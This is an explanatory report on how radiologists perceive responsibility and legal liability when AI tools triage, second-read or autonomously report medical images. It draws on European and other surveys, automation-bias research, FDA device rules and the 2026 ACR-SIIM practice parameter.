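# Radiologists' sense of responsibility when AI triages, second-reads or reports images

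## What a radiologist signs for, and the three jobs given to AI

Radiology uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose, and sometimes treat, disease. These images come from X-rays, ultrasound, computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and the specialist doctors who interpret them are called radiologists. Many patients never meet the radiologist who reads their scan. They get a written report, usually through the doctor who requested the test, and whoever signs the report is responsible for what it says.

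Hospitals now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). In 2025, 75% of UK radiology departments used AI tools, up from 69% in 2024, according to *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, the Royal College of Radiologists' summary of its yearly census. Some tools reorder the queue of scans and others mark suspicious spots. In parts of breast screening, AI does the work of one of the two human readers, and since September 2026 European regulation has allowed one product to report a breast X-ray as normal without a doctor looking at it. Radiologists may feel responsible for these tools' mistakes whether or not a professional body or a court would hold them responsible, and the decisions they make when reading scans may not match either their sense of responsibility or the formal rules.

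### From image to signed report

A scan starts with a request from a family doctor, surgeon or emergency physician (the referrer), who describes the patient's symptoms and ideally asks a specific question, such as whether a fall has broken a hip. A radiographer takes the images, which join a worklist, the digital queue of scans waiting for a radiologist. The radiologist opens the scan, compares it with any earlier ones and dictates a report, often into voice-recognition software. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body, suggests a format in its *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*. The report gives details of the patient and examination, then the findings, then an "impression" with a diagnosis where possible and suggestions for further tests where they would help. The radiologist proofreads the text, since a missing "no" or a "left"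 in place of "right" can seriously harm the patient, and then signs it.

The signed final report is what the American College of Radiology calls "the definitive documentation" of the result, and it stays in the patient's record. A hospital may act on a preliminary report before the final one is ready, for instance at night, but the treating doctor has to hear about any important change in the final version. Urgent findings cannot wait for the final report, so a radiologist who sees a collapsed lung should contact the treating doctor directly and note having done so. The referrer shares the responsibility for obtaining the result and acting on it, so the radiologist's responsibility had limits well before AI arrived.

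In US hospitals, a federal rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2020), the agency that runs the large public health insurance schemes, requires the radiologist to "sign reports of his or her interpretations". The signer vouches that the interpretation is their own. One Ohio hospital's policy, the University of Toledo's *Report Signatures* (2023), requires every report to be signed before it leaves the department, to verify that it is accurate. Under the Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025), a report should make clear if one radiologist dictated it and another signed it.

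A signature is best understood as a statement that the radiologist looked at the images, found them good enough to read, reached this interpretation and will answer for it. It does not guarantee that the diagnosis is right. The American College of Radiology warns that even a doctor who follows its guidance will not always reach an accurate diagnosis, and asks only for a reasonable course of action. A radiologist who misses a cancer that most competent colleagues would also have missed may have done nothing wrong.

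British radiologists have applied that idea to AI. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) requires a report to show its author's name, professional status and registration number, and to label any AI-generated content. A named human author must review, verify and approve whatever the AI contributed, and that author "is responsible for the final report". The standards also forbid using AI-generated formats to "imply a degree of scrutiny that has not taken place". An AI draft can list a dozen organs as normal in a second, and a radiologist who signs it after looking closely at only three would be vouching for the other nine as well.

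### Double reading, consensus and recall

Breast screening in much of Europe divides the work differently. Screening programmes invite women without symptoms for mammograms (breast X-rays) at fixed intervals, which in England means every three years from age 50 up to the 71st birthday. Readers examine thousands of mammograms to find a few cancers. Around 97% of the images are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that makes AI for breast screening.

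The usual safeguard is double reading, in which two readers judge the same mammogram independently. England's *Breast screening pathway requirements*, as updated in January 2025, require it for every screening examination and hold the reader who enters a result in the national computer system "directly responsible" for it. Some readers are specially trained radiographers rather than radiologists. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* recommend double over single reading, but only conditionally and on evidence of moderate certainty. Solveig Hofvind, who heads Norway's screening programme, and the radiologist Christoph Lee described American practice, by contrast, as a "single-reader paradigm" in an editorial quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?*.

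Two readers will sometimes disagree about a mammogram. Public Health England's *Arbitration guidance*, a 2016 document since withdrawn, describes arbitration as the process for cases where readers differ on whether a woman should return for tests or go back to routine screening. Some programmes have the readers discuss the case until they agree, and others bring in a third reader or a panel. Radiologists decide about flagged or disputed mammograms at this consensus or arbitration step.

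Recall means calling a screened woman back for further tests. In England she goes to an assessment clinic for a physical examination, more imaging and, where necessary, a needle biopsy. A "responsible assessor", named on the computer record, oversees her case and checks that she has had the right investigations. If she doesn't have a biopsy, a second assessor reviews the case, where possible, before the woman returns to routine screening. Recall can find a cancer early, but it can also put a healthy woman through weeks of anxiety and a biopsy, so recalling everyone is not a careful way to read.

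### One mammogram, three arrangements

If a 58-year-old woman's mammogram shows a faint cluster of white specks, possibly an early cancer, what happens next depends on the job the screening service has given to AI.

In triage, the AI scores each image as it arrives and moves suspicious scans up the worklist, or likely normal ones down. If it scores the specks as suspicious, the two readers open the mammogram that morning. If it misjudges them, the readers still open the mammogram, but some days later. Either way, they see the whole image, can disregard the score, and sign the result as before. The AI controls only the order in which they read the scans. A few days' delay may do little harm in screening, but an hour can matter a great deal for a patient with bleeding in the brain.

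For second reading, a screening programme either replaces one of the two human readers with AI or adds AI to them. If it replaces one, a radiologist and the AI each read the woman's mammogram. If both readings are normal, she gets a normal result after only one human has looked. If either reader flags the mammogram, the case goes to consensus, where radiologists look at it again and decide whether to recall her. The AI cannot recall anyone, and the radiologists can overrule it. But its flag can require them to make a decision they would not otherwise have faced, and if they dismiss the flag and she turns out to have cancer, they are responsible for the dismissal. The result carries their names, since the AI has no professional registration.

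European guidelines are cautious about removing the second human reader. As of July 2026, the European Commission suggests AI support for double reading but suggests against replacing two human readers with one reader and AI, in both cases on evidence of very low certainty. Ten Italian scientific societies have chosen a mixed arrangement in which the AI's score determines whether a mammogram gets one human reader or two, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Italy issues guidelines on how to use breast AI*. As in triage, a radiologist still sees every image.

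In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the final report. If it classes the 58-year-old's mammogram as clearly normal, she gets a normal result and no human opens the image. Vara announced the first European certification for this use in mammography in September 2026. Examinations that its AI doesn't class as clearly normal still go to at least one radiologist, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara calls the product "autonomous triage", which is confusing because most radiologists use "triage" to mean a process in which somebody reads every scan.

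No radiologist has seen this woman's case, so none can overrule the AI and none has an interpretation to sign. Humans instead control the AI at the level of the clinic. Vara's monitoring system tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns the site to full radiologist reading if the figures drift outside set limits. That could catch a scanner upgrade that throws the AI off, but I would not expect it to catch the specks in one woman's images.

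The line between helping with a report and issuing one is less clear in hospitals than these arrangements suggest, because an AI result can appear in a patient's record, where other doctors can act on it, before a radiologist has opened the scan. The American College of Radiology, in its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with a society for imaging informatics, asks practices to consider whether AI output should go straight into the record or wait for review by a "qualified end-user". This is roughly a practitioner who could read the same image without the AI and can judge whether the AI's output is valid.

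Tools that assist a human reader are currently by far the most common. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which the clinical directors of all UK radiology departments answered, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images and 26% used it for triage. These figures give little indication of the share of scans on which AI is used, because a hospital with one stroke tool counts the same as one that runs AI on every chest X-ray.

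Checking the AI is itself work. One radiologist said in the census that AI slows their reporting of acute strokes because they often find it wrong and "then have to explain this in my report". Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medicine and imaging, similarly complained in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that radiologists have to track down every detection and work out which are false.

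### Feeling responsible, answering for it, and paying for it

"Responsible" can mean at least three things. Felt responsibility is a radiologist's sense that they must answer for an outcome, regardless of the law. Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a decision to patients, employers or a professional body. Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for harm.

Felt responsibility, accountability and liability usually go together, but they need not. Suppose an English screening unit one day gets permission to use autonomous reporting, and the AI reports the 58-year-old's mammogram as normal. Fourteen months later she finds a lump, and it is cancer. The radiologist who runs the unit never saw the image, but she feels responsible because she argued for buying the software. Under the *Breast screening pathway requirements*, the unit has to review the images of any woman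 whose cancer appears between screening appointments and, where necessary, tell her openly what the review found. If that task falls to the radiologist, she is accountable, but she might not be liable to pay the woman compensation. One proposal listed in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) would make the manufacturer solely liable when AI works autonomously, and others would split liability between the manufacturer and the hospital trust or the government.

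Conversely, a radiologist who signs a faulty AI draft at the end of a long shift may attribute the error to the software and still be liable. This makes some common statements about responsibility hard to interpret. For example, some members told the Royal College of Radiologists that a degree of responsibility "should and will always lie with the clinician", however much the AI did. They could have meant moral, professional or legal responsibility, and a radiologist could accept one of these while rejecting another.

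### Automation bias, and what the evidence can show

A signature on an AI-assisted report has value only if the signer really checked. The main reason for doubt is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, gives the example of a trainee whose AI highlights a small spot as suspicious. The trainee looks harder at the spot than they otherwise would and interprets it to fit the AI's label. The same bias can also lead a reader to overlook a real abnormality because the AI marked nothing there.

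The AI is often right and a sensible reader will take account of it, so agreeing with it is not in itself a sign of automation bias. To detect the bias, researchers need cases where they know the truth and the AI is wrong. Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss good advice because it comes from a machine. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* discusses this "algorithmic aversion" alongside automation bias. Wu suggests that trainees interpret an image before they see the AI's assessment, so that they have their own judgement to compare with it.

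Surveys and interviews can't establish how often radiologists defer to AI, because they record only what people say, and often only a small group of people. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (2026) reports on a questionnaire sent in May 2024 to the 2,264 members of the US-based Society of Breast Imaging, of whom 162 (7.2%) replied. Those 162 may well have been keener on AI than their colleagues, or more worried about it. A survey like this is still good evidence that a view exists and of the reasons people give for it, but weak evidence of how many radiologists hold it.

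Reading experiments record behaviour. Researchers show radiologists images for which the researchers already know the correct diagnosis, vary the AI's advice, and count how often the radiologists change their answers. This can reveal habits that the radiologists would deny or have never noticed. But the radiologists know that they are in a study and that no patient is waiting for the result. Screening trials and hospital records cover real patients and real consequences, but a database entry showing that a patient was recalled does not include the radiologist's reasons.

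Mock-jury studies measure how people other than radiologists assign blame. Researchers give members of the public an invented malpractice case, change a detail such as whether the AI had flagged the cancer, and ask whether the radiologist should be liable. The participants hear no witnesses and do not deliberate for days, so their verdicts are better evidence of which details shift blame than of what a real court would decide. Written rules also have limits as evidence. The American College of Radiology states that its practice parameters are not meant to set a legal standard of care, so a radiologist can depart from one without being negligent.

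## Surveys that ask radiologists who is liable when AI is wrong

In late 2018 and again in early 2024, the European Society of Radiology emailed its members a questionnaire about what AI would mean for their work. Both asked, in almost identical words, who will be legally responsible for what AI produces. Both times, the two most common answers were that radiologists will be responsible and that responsibility will be shared, but neither received a majority.

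### The European question and its answers

*Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) reports the first survey. The society emailed about 24,000 members in November 2018, and 675 of them (2.8%) completed the questionnaire. About 94% of respondents were qualified radiologists, and half worked in university or teaching hospitals. Respondents could choose one answer to the question of who, in the next five to ten years, "will take the legal responsibility of AI-system output". The options were radiologists, other physicians (such as the doctor who requested the scan), developers of AI applications, insurance companies, "shared responsibility" and "other".

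Radiologists and shared responsibility tied with 277 votes each, or 41.0%. Developers got 10.2%, insurance companies 3.6% and other physicians 1.0%. Codari and colleagues found the result somewhat unexpected, because 55% of the same respondents thought patients would not accept an AI report that no physician had approved. If a physician has to approve every report, that physician would seem the natural person to hold liable for it. They took the answers as a sign of caution. In 2018 it was unclear whether a radiologist would be able to correct an AI's output or record a different opinion, and few people would agree to be liable for something they might not be able to change.

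Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on radiology*, repeated the question between January and March 2024. The society emailed about 28,000 members, and 572 (2.0%) completed the survey. Respondents chose radiologists in 44.6% of answers, shared responsibility in 36.9%, developers in 11.9%, insurance companies in 3.7% and other physicians in 2.3%.

The figures are too weak to show that European radiologists have become more willing to see themselves as liable. The 95% confidence intervals for the answer "radiologists", which show how far chance alone could move the result, overlap: 37.3% to 44.9% in 2018 and 40.5% to 48.8% in 2024. The mix of respondents also changed. The share who were neither radiologists nor radiology residents (doctors training in the specialty) rose from 1.3% in 2018 to 23.6% in 2024, when most of them were radiographers.

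Zanardo and colleagues did not break the liability answers down by profession, so the 44.6% who chose "radiologists" is a share of all respondents, including 135 who were neither radiologists nor residents. Among radiologists and residents alone, the share could be anywhere from 27%, if all 135 chose "radiologists", to 58%, if none did. It is probably well inside that range, but radiographers joining the survey could easily account for the change of 3.6 percentage points since 2018.

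### How radiologists explain their answers

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at a cancer institute in Amsterdam and a city hospital in Zurich, all of whom had used AI in clinical work or research. Nine were willing to take full responsibility for an AI-related error. Four were unsure who should be responsible, and another four thought the developer or producer should be, particularly where AI runs without human supervision.

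Fifteen of the 18 also stressed human oversight, and the radiologists consistently wanted to keep the final decision. This probably helps to explain why so many accepted responsibility, since it is easier to answer for your own decision. Several participants in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a 2026 interview study in cancer care, said that responsibility lay with them as clinicians because the AI supports them and they check its results. One said that if a patient gets a wrong interpretation, "it's always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

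Another participant in the cancer study said developers had a separate duty to keep false positives low, use large enough datasets and measure performance against established benchmarks. Someone could hold both views, with the developer responsible for the quality of the tool and the radiologist for each report. The only answer on the European questionnaire that fit this position was "shared responsibility".

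Having the final say is a good reason for radiologists to accept responsibility only if they exercise their own judgement. Chupetlovska and colleagues warn that a heavy workload makes AI attractive and also makes radiologists more likely to check its output superficially. Seven of their interviewees worried about automation bias or dependence on AI, though mostly as a problem for the future. One instead expected AI to make them more alert because they would want to catch its mistakes.

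### Answers from other countries

Not all surveys of radiologists ask about liability. In *Knowledge, Attitudes, Perceptions, and Practices Related to Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, Goyal, Sakhi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 404 Indian radiologists and residents about their training, their interest in AI and their fear of losing work to it, but reported nothing on who should be responsible for its errors.

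No large recent survey of radiologists outside Europe asked who is liable, but one of doctors in general did. The Korea Health Industry Development Institute, a public agency, surveyed 2,125 doctors in October 2025 with the help of the Korean Medical Association. According to Asia Business Daily's *Half of Doctors Have Used Medical AI*, 35.3% thought responsibility for an accident should be joint, 26.9% chose the AI company and 18.0% chose the individual doctor. The survey is still relevant to radiology because 83.3% of the doctors who had used medical AI had used it to interpret images.

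| Year | Country | Number | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (Codari and colleagues) | Mostly Europe | 675, of whom 94% were radiologists | Who will take legal responsibility for AI output in 5–10 years? (one answer) | Radiologists 41.0%, shared 41.0%, developers 10.2% |
| 2024 (Zanardo and colleagues) | Mostly Europe | 572, of whom 61% were radiologists | The same | Radiologists 44.6%, shared 36.9%, developers 11.9% |
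| 2025 (Asia Business Daily) | South Korea | 2,125 doctors of all kinds | Who is responsible if an accident happens? | Joint 35.3%, AI company 26.9%, doctor 18.0% |
| Published 2026 (Chupetlovska and colleagues) | Netherlands and Switzerland | 18 radiologists, interviewed | Who is accountable for AI-related errors? (open discussion) | Themselves 9, developers 4, unsure 4 |

The Korean doctors were less than half as likely as the European respondents to choose the clinician alone, and more than twice as likely to choose the company. This may be because Korean law is different, because most of the Korean doctors were presumably not radiologists, or because the word "accident" suggests an injured patient, unlike "AI-system output". The surveys cannot separate these explanations.

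*Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a December 2025 review of research on physicians, also found no clear consensus on who should be legally responsible for AI's mistakes. For example, a study in Oman pointed to liability shared between doctors and manufacturers, while an international survey put the main responsibility on the doctors using the tool. Only three of the studies in the review, or 3%, mentioned malpractice.

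### How the wording changes the result

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers ask the question, most clearly from whether respondents can name more than one responsible party. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, a Romanian survey published in September 2026, let them name several. Asked about an incorrect AI-assisted diagnosis, 77.4% named the clinician, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution.

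The format of the question alone could explain most of the gap between the Romanian respondents, who seem to blame every party far more, and the European radiologists. A European respondent who thought that radiologists and developers would both be liable had to tick "shared responsibility", and so was not counted under either. If everyone who ticked "shared" in 2024 had both parties in mind, 81% of respondents expected radiologists to bear at least some of the legal responsibility, and 49%, rather than 12%, expected the same of developers. These figures are very close to the Romanian ones, though the match is partly luck, since dentistry and radiology are different fields and nobody knows what each respondent meant by "shared".

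In the European surveys, the combined share for "radiologists" and "shared" was 82% in 2018 and 81% in 2024, which suggests that opinion was steadier than the headline figures imply. Combining the answers does not explain the Korean result, though, because only 53% of the Korean doctors chose either joint responsibility or the individual doctor.

Respondents may also be more likely to choose shared responsibility when the option names who shares it. In *Preparing future dentists for artificial intelligence* (2026), 73.2% of Chinese dental students and trainees chose responsibility shared among AI developers, doctors and medical organisations. That is about twice the European figure for "shared", although students who have never signed a report may see the matter differently.

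The European questionnaire did not specify who would share responsibility. *Radiologist burnout*, a paper from January 2026, nevertheless describes the 41% in the first survey as favouring responsibility shared "by the radiologist and the manufacturer". Some respondents may have meant that, but others may have been thinking of the hospital, which was not listed even though hospitals employ many radiologists and may be the ones that pay.

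A second problem is that "responsible" and "liable" differ in meaning. Respondents to the European survey were asked to predict who will be liable. A radiologist could answer "radiologists" because she thinks this is right, or because she expects the courts to treat her unfairly. Codari and colleagues blur the difference by asking who "will" take legal responsibility but captioning the chart of answers as showing who "should". Similarly, Zanardo and colleagues write that 45% of respondents "call for" the radiologist's responsibility, which the question cannot establish.

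The interviews in Amsterdam and Zurich come closer to measuring radiologists' sense of responsibility, because they recorded what radiologists were willing to take on. But a radiologist who offered to take "full responsibility" was not necessarily offering to pay compensation. *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry* treats this distinction more carefully, stating that it measured perceptions of responsibility, not how the law would or should divide liability.

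It also matters whether a human has checked the AI's work. The phrase "AI-system output" covers both a mark on a scan that a radiologist then reads and a finished report that no radiologist has seen. The American College of Radiology's *Who Is Responsible and Liable* (2022) treated these cases differently. It put responsibility on the radiologist because no diagnostic radiology AI had US clearance to work alone, and left open whether this would change if one did. The four interviewees who named developers had a similar distinction in mind. Respondents to the European surveys had to guess which case the question meant, so people who agreed about both cases could have given different answers.

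Patients have answered a more specific question about errors made when a radiologist and AI both interpret the images. Silverberg reported in the Radiological Society of North America's *Daily Bulletin* that 20% of patients would hold the radiologist alone accountable and 63% would hold both accountable. It would be useful to ask radiologists the same question, then ask it again about a scan that only the AI had read.

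### How much a 2% response can support

The 255 people who chose "radiologists" in 2024 were fewer than 1% of those the society had emailed. The confidence intervals cover only the error expected from a random sample, and the respondents were not one, because they were members who chose to complete a ten-minute questionnaire about AI.

Codari and colleagues report that countries with more members also supplied more respondents. That makes it less likely that one or two countries drove the result, but it cannot show that the Italians or Germans who replied thought like those who did not. Zanardo and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection, but still suggest that the society's members have no great fear of AI, because worried members would have used the survey to say so. This argument is not convincing, because a radiologist who dreads the subject might just as easily ignore the emailed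 survey.

Most respondents also did not use AI in clinical practice (only 20% did in 2018, and 48% in 2024), so for them an AI error was hypothetical. Reports that no radiologist had read were even more hypothetical, because Vara's certification for mammography was more than two years away when the 2024 survey closed.

Many respondents probably knew little about the relevant law. In the 2024 survey, only 19% of respondents, and 29% of those who used AI, said they were familiar with both the European classification of medical AI and the rules for monitoring it once it is on the market. These rules cover products, so a doctor could know nothing about them and still understand malpractice law. However, in *Assessing Clinicians' Legal Concerns and the Need for a Regulatory Framework* (2025), 58.5% of 357 Saudi health workers said they were not at all familiar with the legal implications of AI,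 and only 7% said they were very familiar.

The European surveys are therefore poor evidence of where liability will fall, and a 45% result in them does not establish that 45% of European radiologists hold that view. Among members interested enough to reply, both main answers had plenty of support for more than five years. Very few respondents expected developers alone to be liable. That finding would hold even with considerable bias in who replied, but it might not hold if the question were about AI working alone.

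### Whether using AI changes the answer

In the European surveys, answers about who would be liable hardly changed between 2018 and 2024, although the share of respondents using AI more than doubled. This suggests only weakly that experience with AI doesn't strongly affect whom radiologists expect to be liable, because different people answered each time. Zanardo and colleagues compared users with non-users on their job expectations and knowledge of regulation, but published no such comparison for liability.

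Other studies asked how worried doctors were about liability or accountability, rather than whom they would blame. In Korea, doctors who had used medical AI were slightly less likely to name unclear legal responsibility as a limitation than those who had not (69.1% against 76.0%).

A review of surveys on AI in colonoscopy, *Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), found a much larger gap between two groups of British doctors. In the group where 28% were familiar with AI, 85% raised concerns about accountability, compared with only 19% in the group where 77% were familiar with it. But in a Dutch survey whose respondents were about as familiar with AI as the first British group, 35% raised such concerns, so familiarity alone can't explain the differences.

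*Portraying Ethical Risks of Medical AI* (2026) surveyed 600 Chinese physicians from all specialties in mid-2024. Physicians agreed more strongly that liability was unclear if they had specialised AI training or if their hospitals had procedures for reviewing the ethics of AI. Training may have alerted them to a real gap in the law, or doctors who were already worried may have sought out the training. Either way, concern about liability does not necessarily reflect ignorance, and more education may not reduce it.

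The best evidence on experience comes from Glasgow, where researchers interviewed the same people before and after AI arrived. Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, studied a triage tool that flags chest X-rays with signs of lung cancer so that radiologists report them sooner. They interviewed eight radiologists before the tool came into use and seven at least five months after.

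Beforehand, liability was the main ethical and legal concern, and one radiologist said it was "making a few people feel slightly vulnerable". Some were wary at first of disagreeing with the software. Afterwards they were comfortable overriding it and thought liability would be no more of an issue than it already was. They reasoned that the software looked at each X-ray in isolation, while they could also see the patient's history and earlier images.

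Trust in the software does not explain the radiologists' views, since three of them had no confidence in its ability to detect signs of lung cancer. Seeing it make mistakes may even have made it easier to overrule, but the study was too small to test this. Steel and colleagues also heard little from sceptics, because only one member of staff who refused to use the software took part. The software was for triage, so a radiologist still read every X-ray. The same radiologists might have felt differently about software that issued reports without them.

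The software could still affect the work of radiologists who felt comfortable. One of the radiologists who stressed the value of clinical judgement after the tool's introduction said it had marked the hilar region, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung, as abnormal in young patients. The radiologist had set those X-rays aside and asked a colleague to look at them. Without the AI's input, the radiologist said, "I would have called it normal and just carried on".

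## United States rules and professional policy on who answers for AI

Glasgow's radiologists felt able to overrule their triage software, and they still read every X-ray themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, has built the same arrangement into its definitions of the main kinds of radiology AI. Those definitions govern what a company may sell, but who pays when a patient is harmed is mostly a matter for state malpractice law. Under that law, a patient usually has to show that the doctor fell short of what a reasonably careful colleague would have done.

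### The physician in device and mammography law

The FDA sorts devices into three classes according to how much control they need. The main types of radiology AI are in class II, the middle class. Before selling such a device, a company normally has to send the agency a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), and wait for the agency to find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (FDA, 2025). The agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices this way in 2025, according to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*.

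FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved software tools for detecting breast cancer, lung nodules and tooth decay from class III, which has the strictest controls, to class II, on the understanding that they "direct the clinician's attention" to parts of an image. Federal regulations now define four types of software, and each definition leaves some of the work to a physician.

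| Type | What the software does | What it leaves to the physician |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts clinicians to scans that may be urgent | Reading every scan, since the software may not remove any from the queue |
| Detection | Marks parts of an image that may be abnormal | Reading the whole image and making the diagnosis |
| Diagnosis | Assesses how suspicious a lesion looks | Decisions about diagnosis and treatment |
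| Detection and diagnosis | Finds abnormalities and assesses them | A complete review of the image, taking account of the patient's history |

These definitions give a radiologist good grounds for overruling the software. They also let a manufacturer argue that the physician, not the product, made the diagnosis. A radiologist who looks only at the spots detection software marks is using it in a way the FDA has not cleared. But the FDA regulates products and does not supervise doctors as they read images, so it would probably not learn of it.

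Mammography has stricter rules about who may read the images. The Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and its regulations allow only a qualified "interpreting physician" to interpret a mammogram. That physician needs a state licence, either specialist certification or equivalent training, and at least 60 hours of education in mammography. To stay qualified, they must read at least 960 mammograms every two years. Each report must name the interpreting physician and give an overall assessment, such as "negative" or "suspicious". The clinic must also follow up its positive results, compare them with biopsy findings and analyse the figures for each physician separately.

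A named physician is therefore accountable for each American mammogram, and for any pattern of errors across many of them. Malpractice law still determines whether that physician is liable for a missed cancer. The rule also limits what AI can replace. A European programme with two readers can replace one with AI and still have a human interpret every mammogram. American clinics mostly use one reader, so replacing that reader with AI would leave no interpreting physician to name on the report.

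### The petition to skip premarket review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes radiology AI, asked the FDA to let some manufacturers sell new products of all four types without a 510(k). In its petition, docket FDA-2025-P-5560, the company cited an "innovation gap" between the US and other places, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. To skip the 510(k) for new triage software, a manufacturer would have needed an earlier clearance for triage software. For the other three types, an earlier clearance for any one of them would have been enough for all three.

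Harrison.ai offered extra conditions in exchange. Manufacturers would monitor their products after sale, make the AI's results exportable and put the instructions inside the software. They could sell only to sites that trained staff on the device and identified which users could interpret the images without it. By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days.

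When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks among other things whether users would readily notice a harmful change in the device before it hurt anyone. Harrison.ai said they would, because the users are licensed radiologists who see the images alongside the AI's output. On this argument, radiologists would be checking the product's safety as well as diagnosing the patient.

In its reply (2026), sent on 24 February, the American College of Radiology (ACR) reported its members' concerns and listed ten recommendations in case the FDA granted the petition with modifications, but it did not ask the agency to refuse outright. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) accepted that the petition identified real problems but opposed the exemption as inadequate and potentially harmful.

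ACR members worried that the exemption would "effectively redirect responsibility for assuring device safety and effectiveness" from the FDA and manufacturers to clinics and users. US radiology providers get no dedicated payment for validating or monitoring AI. Large institutions might absorb the cost, but the ACR expected most practices, especially small ones, to depend on the manufacturer's assurances.

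A radiologist who signs a report answers for one patient's images. To answer for the software, she would have to check how well it works on her clinic's scanners and patients, which is a much larger job. It requires a large set of cases with known outcomes and someone able to analyse them, neither of which her training as a radiologist provides.

Members were also unsure how the exemption would affect their liability. The ACR acknowledged the exemption would not directly change the liability rules, but thought it could affect how courts and hospitals interpret the standard of care. For example, a patient's lawyer might ask why a radiologist had relied on software that no regulator had examined.

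The ACR also wrote in its reply that radiologists who disagree with AI rarely interrupt their work to report it to the FDA's database of device problems. More often they put their own interpretation in the report and move on. That may be adequate for the patient, but a tool could be wrong every day in hundreds of hospitals without the FDA hearing of it. The ACR wanted a separate, simpler reporting route and a requirement for manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry. It gave its own registry as an example, so it had an interest in this recommendation.

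The ACR also suggested that, if every user could interpret the images unaided, the FDA could consider dropping its requirement for evidence that the AI improves readers' performance and assess only the AI's standalone accuracy. This suggestion is harder to defend, because automation bias could make a radiologist who reads well without AI read worse with it, and testing the software alone would not detect this.

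### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition in a letter of 1 April 2026. The petition had drawn more than 45 public comments, most of them opposed. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued that the exemption was against the public interest and that it had no legal power to grant it.

The FDA denied the exemption request partly because an earlier clearance reveals little about a company's next product. Carey reports that the FDA reviewed all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for detection or diagnosis software. It had put every application on hold before clearing it, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had an authorised product. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* notes that the FDA also refused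 to rely on manufacturers' own monitoring plans.

The FDA also rejected the claim that radiologists would notice the AI's faults. When a radiologist reads an image, it may not yet be known whether the patient has the disease, so a disagreement with the AI doesn't show which of them is wrong. By the time the answer is known, the patient may already have been misdiagnosed. The FDA pointed out that in screening mammography, a physician cannot definitively tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

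The FDA's decision is consistent with its own device definitions, which depend on a physician to make the diagnosis, because making a diagnosis is a different task from noticing that a product has got worse. A competent radiologist can reach her own conclusion about a mammogram, whatever the AI has marked, but she can't tell from it whether an update has made the software miss one more cancer in every thousand women. The decision leaves her responsible for her reading, and keeps manufacturers and the regulator responsible for testing the product before it reaches her.

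Manufacturers can still change a product without a new application each time if the FDA has approved a plan for those changes in advance. The agency recommended this option to companies that had hoped for the exemption.

### The qualified end-user and the governance group

In May 2026 the ACR approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). It covers software that the FDA regulates and some that it doesn't, including tools based on generative AI.

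The text that the American College of Radiology sent to its council for approval required a qualified end-user to be a licensed physician who was trained in the particular tool and could do the same work without it. A chest radiologist who had never learned how the tool works would not qualify, nor would an emergency doctor who knew the tool well but could not interpret a chest CT unaided.

Qualified end-users should know when the AI has run, what data it used, what its intended use is and where it performs badly. They should also understand how its performance depends on the scanner, the patient and how common the disease is. Even if the software is equally good at recognising cancer in both settings, its false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong) will be higher in screening, where few women have cancer, than in a clinic for women with lumps. A radiologist who doesn't know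 this could give a flag too much weight in screening and too little in the clinic.

Each practice should set up a governance group to select AI tools, test them locally, monitor them and withdraw them if necessary, so that individual radiologists do not have to choose and monitor the software alone. At least one member should be an imaging physician able to lead the process. The group's minutes should record its decisions, any risks it has accepted and the conditions under which it would stop using a tool. If a radiologist in the group asks for a particular product, neither that radiologist nor the manufacturer should take part in the decision on it.

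Under this division, some failures are clearly the responsibility of the governance group and not of the radiologist who signed the report. If a hospital buys a tool tested only on adults and runs it on children, a radiologist who notices should disregard the output, but the group was wrong to allow that use. The division may make little difference in a small practice, because the text allows one person to hold several roles. The radiologist who signs the reports may also run the governance group, still without payment for the extra work.

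The ACR has no authority over manufacturers, so it can ask less of them. The FDA already requires them to provide instructions for use, and the ACR encourages them to also describe their training data, report performance in different patient groups and explain what has changed in each new version.

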